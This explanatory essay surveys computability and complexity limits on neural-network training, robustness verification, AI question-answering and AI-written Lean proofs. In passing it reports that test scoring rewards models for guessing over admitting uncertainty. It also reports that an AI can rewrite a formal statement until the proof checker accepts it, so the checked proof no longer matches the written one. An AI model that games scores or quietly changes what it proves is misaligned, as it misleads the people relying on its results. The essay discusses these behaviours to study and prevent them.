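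Exact recovery is a very strict requirement. A network that always returns 0 fails it, even though it is within 0.001 of the tent everywhere. Boche and colleagues show that an algorithm can always succeed if a small error on the training examples is acceptable. The algorithm goes one by one through the networks of the given architecture whose weights are fractions, and stops when one fits the examples closely enough. If a bound on the original network's weights is known, the guarantee extends to a small region around each example, so a sufficiently fine grid of examples can cover the whole input region.

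This positive result requires the examples to come from a network of the same architecture, so that a perfect fit exists. Yunseok Lee, Holger Boche and Gitta Kutyniok had already proved that without this condition, no algorithm can reach a nearly minimal training loss on every dataset, even for simple networks.

### What rounding removes

If all numbers are multiples of 0.001, for example, one can multiply them by 1,000 and work with whole numbers. An algorithm can read a whole number completely and decide whether two of them are equal, which it cannot do for real numbers given only by approximations. Most of the barriers then disappear:

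| Task | With real numbers | With rounded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify every input in a bounded, connected region | Impossible if there is more than one class | Always possible |
| Fit training examples that came from a network | Possible with any positive error | Possible with no error |
| Recover the whole network from suitable examples | Impossible in general | Possible |

Classification becomes possible because a bounded region contains only finitely many rounded inputs, and a program can store the right class for each in a table. This guarantee is weak because the theorem gives no method for finding those classes, and a 32 × 32 picture with 256 levels of grey has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible versions. If the inputs can be arbitrarily large whole numbers, no finite table can cover them all, and classification can again involve undecidable questions such as the halting problem.

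An algorithm can fit the training examples by testing all networks with whole-number weights until one gives every label exactly. The search always ends if the examples came from such a network, but it may take far too long, and the network it finds can be wrong on other inputs.

The result on recovering the whole network is also weaker than it appears, because it allows the examples to be chosen by someone who knows the network. One could number all the networks and use the input 1,000 as the example for network 1,000. The algorithm would then identify the network without looking at the label. No useful training method works like this, so the theorem is not evidence that ordinary rounded data are enough to recover a network.

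### Is the rounded problem the right one?

Solving a rounded problem exactly does not always solve the original one. In the kitchen example, rounding a tiny negative δ to 0 can lead even an exact solver to choose the wrong food.

No algorithm can check in general whether the answer to the rounded problem is close enough to an answer to the original. Suppose a checker could always confirm this after enough digits. An algorithm could then round the input to one digit, two digits and so on, and return the first answer that the checker confirmed. This would solve the original problem, so no such checker exists for a non-computable problem.

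Boche and colleagues use a similar argument to conclude that rounding is itself "a non-computable task". They prove that for a non-computable function f and small ε, no algorithm can always decide whether rounding x to a whole number changes f(x) by less than ε. However, the same is true of the computable function f(x) = x. If x and ε are both 0.25, rounding changes f(x) by exactly 0.25, and an algorithm that reads x only approximately can never determine whether the change is less than ε. The argument about the checker is therefore better evidence of a real difficulty than the formal result.

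Rounding does no harm if the original problem already consists of whole numbers, as in the classification of digital photographs. In an MRI scan, however, the stored measurements only approximate physical quantities, so rounding moves the error from the computation to the description of the problem, where the solver cannot detect it.

Rounding can also make learning harder. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) constructs a learning problem that needs only a fixed number of examples if they contain exact real numbers. If every number is rounded to q binary digits, the required number of examples grows at least in proportion to q.

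### Computable but too slow

If a problem has finitely many possible solutions, an algorithm can try them all, but this may take too long. Doron-Arad and Mossel study training in which the weights are fractions of limited length. The problem is to decide whether a given network has a permitted choice of weights whose total loss on a given dataset is at or below a given threshold.

The difficulty depends on the function each unit applies. For ReLU and other piecewise linear functions, the problem is NP-complete, so an algorithm can check a proposed set of weights in polynomial time. For polynomials such as x², the problem is #P-hard in deep networks. The class #P contains counting problems, such as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

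With polynomial activations, the number of digits can grow exponentially with depth. If a network starts with 3 and squares the result in each of 50 successive layers, the output has about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ binary digits. With ReLU, each layer adds only about as many digits as its weights have, plus a few for the additions. Deep networks with polynomial units can also encode long calculations whose individual digits are hard to predict. Length alone doesn't cause this second difficulty. Repeatedly squaring 2 also gives a very long number, but its binary digits are just a 1 followed by zeros.

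Even a single step of gradient descent can then be hard. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that finding a particular binary digit of the gradient is #P-hard. They also show that deciding whether one entry of the gradient is positive is probably intractable, under two unproved assumptions. This difficulty doesn't appear in models with exact real arithmetic, because they count every multiplication as one step, however many digits the numbers have.

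These are worst-case results, and the main theorem on training uses an unusual loss function that picks out one digit of a very large number. The result for the standard hinge loss is somewhat weaker. Ordinary software also avoids the problem by rounding after each operation, so one training step takes polynomial time but no longer computes the exact gradient.

Given enough time, an algorithm could solve any of these problems, and the ReLU training problem would even have a polynomial-time algorithm if P equalled NP. But extra time cannot remove the barrier in the kitchen problem with inexact input.

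### Verification questions that algorithms can answer

A program can avoid the barriers for real numbers if it is allowed to give no answer for some inputs. In *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, Crook, Morgan and colleagues define classifiers in a way that allows this. For example, a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line gives no answer for points exactly on the line, which makes it continuous in the sense that computable analysis requires.

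They show that an algorithm can search for adversarial examples near a given input x. It receives the classifier and a distance ε, and has three possible outcomes:

- It reports "safe" if every input within ε of x gets the same class.
- It reports "unsafe" if two inputs less than ε from x get different classes.
- It gives no answer in the remaining cases, such as when the classifier leaves a nearby input unclassified and no two inputs less than ε from x get different classes.

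Suppose a classifier labels numbers as positive or negative and gives no answer for 0. At x = 0.5, the algorithm outputs "safe" for ε = 0.4 and "unsafe" for ε = 0.6. For ε = 0.5, it runs for ever, because the boundary is exactly 0.5 away.

To show that the region around x is safe, the algorithm can divide it into smaller and smaller pieces until the classifier gives the same class on each whole piece. At the same time, it can test more and more points to look for two with different classes. If either search succeeds, its result is final. In Euclidean space, finitely many pieces are enough whenever the whole region is safe, even though it contains infinitely many points.

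Crook and colleagues also ask whether one additional training example could change the class of a given input. Under mild conditions on the input space, an algorithm can answer this too, though it may again give no answer. In one illustration, a line separates two groups of points, and adding a single point moves the line considerably, so the classification of many inputs depends on that point. A related algorithm allows several new examples but requires them to be at least a chosen distance from the input.

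These questions are easier than computing an exit flag because they depend only on how the classifier or learning method behaves, which the algorithm has complete access to, and not on an unknown correct answer. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would therefore pass the test for adversarial examples on every picture.

Boche and colleagues mention another compromise, an algorithm that always halts but may be wrong on a small set of inputs, with the user choosing in advance how small that set must be. This suits someone who cares about the overall error rate, while an algorithm that may give no answer suits someone who must be able to trust every answer they get.

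Crook and colleagues do not intend their algorithms for practical use and make no claims about speed. For a large network, dividing the space of all images into small enough pieces could take far longer than training the network.

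## What follows for AI that answers questions and writes proofs?

An algorithm that may leave some inputs unanswered can avoid errors that are inevitable for one that always answers. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, apply this idea to AI systems that answer questions. Their paradox combines five results about certain arithmetic problems, each of which can be worded in many ways:

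1. If each problem comes in only one wording, some AI answers all of them correctly.
2. Any AI that answers every wording is wrong infinitely often.
3. Detecting these errors is harder than solving the problems.
4. An AI can give a correct answer that no AI can prove.
5. An AI that may answer "I don't know" can avoid every error.

### One problem in many wordings

The problems are versions of the kitchen problem. In one, a patient called Jen receives two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ units of a drug per second, and needs a total dose of 1 unit in the shortest time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is two seconds of the second treatment. If the two rates are equal, any split of the time between them is correct.

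In earlier sections, algorithms received such numbers as a series of readings. Here the question describes each number in text, such as "1/2" or the code of a program that outputs the number to within 2⁻ⁿ for any n. Two wordings are equivalent if they describe the same numbers. Bastounis and colleagues call an AI consistent if it always answers and, whenever it is right on one wording, is also right on every equivalent one.

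An AI that can read the code has more information than one that only receives readings, so an oracle for the halting problem would be enough for it to solve these problems.

Suppose the class contains one problem with equal rates and infinitely many in which one rate is slightly lower. If each problem has only one wording, an AI can store the wording of the tied problem with a correct answer. For any other text, it runs the programs until the digits show which treatment is faster. If someone rewords the tied problem, this AI runs forever, but it never gives a wrong answer. An AI that had to answer every wording would need another way to handle the tie.

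### Building a question that an AI gets wrong

For any AI that always answers, Bastounis and colleagues construct a question it gets wrong, using the AI's own code. The required dose is now 0.2, and each treatment time must be correct to within 0.1. The question includes a MATLAB program that supplies the two rates. When someone requests the rates to within 2⁻ⁿ, the program follows these steps:

1. It gives the AI this same question and waits up to n seconds for an answer.
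2. If the AI has not answered by then, the program outputs 1/2 for both rates.
3. If the AI answered after t seconds and chose roughly (0, 0.4), which means using only the second treatment, the program lowers the second rate by 4⁻ᵗ. The only correct answer is then (0.4, 0).
4. If the AI gave any other answer, the program lowers the first rate by 4⁻ᵗ, and the only correct answer is (0, 0.4).

The AI is therefore wrong whatever it answers. It cannot find the true rates by running the program first, because the program would wait for the AI's answer. The program's outputs are still valid approximations. If n is less than t, the output 1/2 is wrong by at most 4⁻ᵗ, which is smaller than 2⁻ⁿ.

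The question is at most 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code. The English text takes up 879 of these, and four short pieces of MATLAB code take up the rest. Bastounis and colleagues create N different questions by varying the number of added treatments that deliver nothing, which adds about log₁₀ N characters. A trillion failure questions therefore need about 12 more characters each, but they are all essentially the same question.

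The construction requires an AI that always gives the same answer to the same question. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random meets this condition only if its random choices are fixed in advance. The general proof counts computational steps, whereas the MATLAB version measures running time in seconds. This time varies slightly between runs, so the rates in that version are not strictly fixed.

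### Errors that are hard to detect and answers that are hard to prove

The exit-flag theorem also applies to questions that contain code. A checker that always gives a verdict on the AI's answers is wrong infinitely often, even with access to a correct solution, and the limit of 1/2 on a randomised checker's probability of being right still holds. If a randomised checker without access to a solution could exceed that limit on every question, a deterministic program could go through all possible coin flips and add up the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" until one exceeded 1/2. That program would always give the correct verdict, which is impossible.

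Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of an answer, but this holds only for a guarantee that covers every question in the class. The theorem does not exclude a checker that is right on 95 per cent of the questions people actually ask.

The result about explanations defines an explanation as a proof from the standard axioms of mathematics. A change to the failure question shows why such a proof may not exist. Instead of running the AI, the program searches through all possible proofs. If it finds a proof that some answer to the question is correct, it changes the rates to make that answer wrong. As long as the axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof. Both rates are then exactly 1/2, and (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4) are both correct, but neither has a proof. This reasoning explains why the answers are correct, but it assumes that the axioms are consistent,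 which cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

### What "I don't know" achieves

The AI in the fifth result receives a question and a time limit. It runs the programs in the question and looks for a difference between the rates. If it finds one, it returns the correct answer with a proof. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know" when the time runs out. With enough time, it answers every question in which the rates differ. If they are equal, it always returns "I don't know", even though any division of the treatment time would be correct.

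Bastounis and colleagues define the AI's "I don't know" function as 1 for questions that it answers given enough time, and 0 for all others. This function is in Σ₁, because an answer is final once the AI has found it. It is not in Δ₁, so no algorithm can determine for every question whether more time would help. They infer that a trustworthy AI must sometimes give up without knowing whether it could have succeeded. An AI with one fixed time limit is also never wrong, but it fails to answer some questions that it could have solved with more time.

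They suggest adding such programs to chatbots. When a user states that a question belongs to a particular type, the chatbot would call a program that is trustworthy for that type. This would make the chatbot reliable on those questions, but not on others.

### Do these questions resemble what users ask?

The failure questions are extremely long. If a language model has 100 billion weights, each stored as one character, its failure question has more than 100 billion characters, about as many as 100,000 long books contain. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the question needs to include only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic. That part may be short if the AI passes arithmetic to a separate solver, but a language model uses the same weights for many subjects.

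They also argue that an AI with human-level intelligence cannot limit the length of the questions it answers. A person could find the last digit of 00…01, however long it is, by scrolling to the end. But scrolling skips nearly all of the text, so this example does not show that a person could answer an equally long question in which every character might matter.

The abstract gives "Tell me the time!" and "What is the time?" as an example of equivalent wordings. The theorem depends on an equivalence that is much harder to recognise, between programs that compute the same number. People cannot always recognise it either. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect errors when a user rephrases an ordinary question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites the paradox in support of AI that can decline to answer. It does not apply the theorem directly to language models, because it does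 not claim that current models are consistent in the required sense.

Statistics explains everyday errors better than non-computability does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A program could store the correct date, so the problem is computable.

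A language model first learns to imitate a large collection of text. If nothing in the text distinguishes a person's true birthday from the other 364 dates, the model can't either. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, we should expect errors on at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

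Later training could teach the model to express uncertainty, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing tests. For example, if tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent.

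An AI can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. If it failed only on questions longer than a billion characters, it would fail on infinitely many questions that nobody is likely to ask. An earlier theorem shows that every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that enough good training data can still make the probability of error as small as one likes, if the distribution of input lengths is known. They assume nothing about the structure of language, so the amount of data needed could be impossibly large. Their result is strong evidence that erring on infinitely many inputs does not imply a high error rate, but not that a low rate is achievable in practice.

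### When the checked proof differs from the written one

In mathematics, an AI can back up its answer with a proof that a computer checks. Even if the AI tries many wrong arguments, the proof checker Lean will not accept a false theorem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution consisted of a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean version. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

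Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who worked on related problems, also used Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that they held back one result because its Lean verification was unfinished.

The Lean proof establishes that a smooth fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. The dispute is about whether the prose argument matches that proof. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two differ in places, so the Lean check does not establish that the prose argument is correct, though they do not claim that it is wrong.

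When an AI translates a written proof into Lean, Lean can accept the translation even if the original is wrong. In a simple experiment, GPT-6 Astra was given the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every x ≥ −1, with a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. An AI can revise its Lean version until Lean accepts it, but Lean checks that version against the formal statement of the theorem, not against the written proof.

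One difference in OpenAI's work concerns the equation

(√2 − 1)·∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

for periodic functions of two variables. To bound the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m, the prose uses derivatives of F up to order m + 4, but the Lean proof uses derivatives up to order m + 5.

Both arguments write F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole numbers k as its frequency. Solving the equation divides each wave by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/|k|, so the wave can grow by a factor of about |k|. With four extra derivatives, the terms of the sum shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|⁴ before the division and 1/|k|³ after it. In two dimensions, the sum converges for any power above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a general bound that requires the terms to shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|⁴ after the division, so it needs a fifth derivative.

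So the prose step appears to be correct, although Lean checked a weaker step. The difference does not affect the Lean theorem, and F has derivatives of every order in this lemma. The difference would matter to a mathematician who wanted to reuse the lemma for a function with only m + 4 derivatives.

A second, larger difference is that the prose and the Lean proof use different methods to bound a term involving the pressure and get different bounds. Nobody appears to have published a reply to the paper.

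### Can an AI always translate a text faithfully?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also claim that faithful translation into Lean is "harder than any computational problem". Their example is a textbook that chooses a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The identity is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, r does not exist and a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the statement.

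Whether r exists depends on whether there is an n such that, for every choice of x₁, …, x₉, the polynomial is not 0. This condition has two alternating phrases, "there is" and "for every". Deciding it for all polynomials has index 2, and definitions with more alternating phrases lead to the problems of every higher index mentioned earlier. A translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to solve all of these problems, so its task has an infinite index. The quoted claim therefore means that the task is harder than any problem with a finite index.

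Lean may not catch the mistake. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so r does not exist. But a standard Lean function returns 0 as the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers. A translation that uses this function sets r to 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". A translator can also make the author's assumption explicit by writing "if such an n exists, then …", without deciding whether one does. Mathematicians normally prove that the objects they define exist, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often translations of ordinary papers fail. The difference between four and five derivatives did not come from an ambiguity of this kind.

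In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen quote Lean users who found serious errors in the translations. Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find any of these without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

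*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model compares each translated statement with the source and sends it back for redrafting if they differ. The system locks the statement before searching for a proof, so the AI cannot make its task easier by changing what it has to prove. However, the reviewing model can also misread the source, so people still need to check the most important statements.

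### Computability as a test of legal demands

Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024), in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act*, propose using computability to judge whether AI can meet legal demands such as transparency and a right to explanation. They interpret trustworthiness strictly, as a guarantee that results are verifiably correct. If no algorithm can solve a problem to every requested accuracy, no program on a digital computer can give this guarantee. The same is true if a solution exists but no algorithm can find it from data. They conclude that digital hardware may be unable to satisfy some legal demands.

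Suppose a law requires a self-driving car to brake if an obstacle is less than 30 metres away, and forbids braking otherwise. No algorithm that receives only approximations of the distance can always obey, because it cannot always distinguish exactly 30 metres from slightly less. If the law allows either action between 30 and 31 metres, the car can measure the distance to within 0.4 metres and brake if the result is below 30.5. Legislators can therefore use computability to notice where a rule needs a margin.

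Boche and colleagues' notion of trustworthiness is less useful as a test of whether a system complies with the law. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, not to be right every time, so a system may comply even if its task is non-computable. A person who asks why a bank refused a loan wants the main reasons, not a mathematical proof. Boche and colleagues acknowledge that their notion is strict and that others are easier to put into practice.

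A task can also be computable even if no system performs it well. If a classifier's inputs are rounded and bounded, a table of correct answers exists, so the task is computable, but the classifier a company wants to sell may not give those answers.
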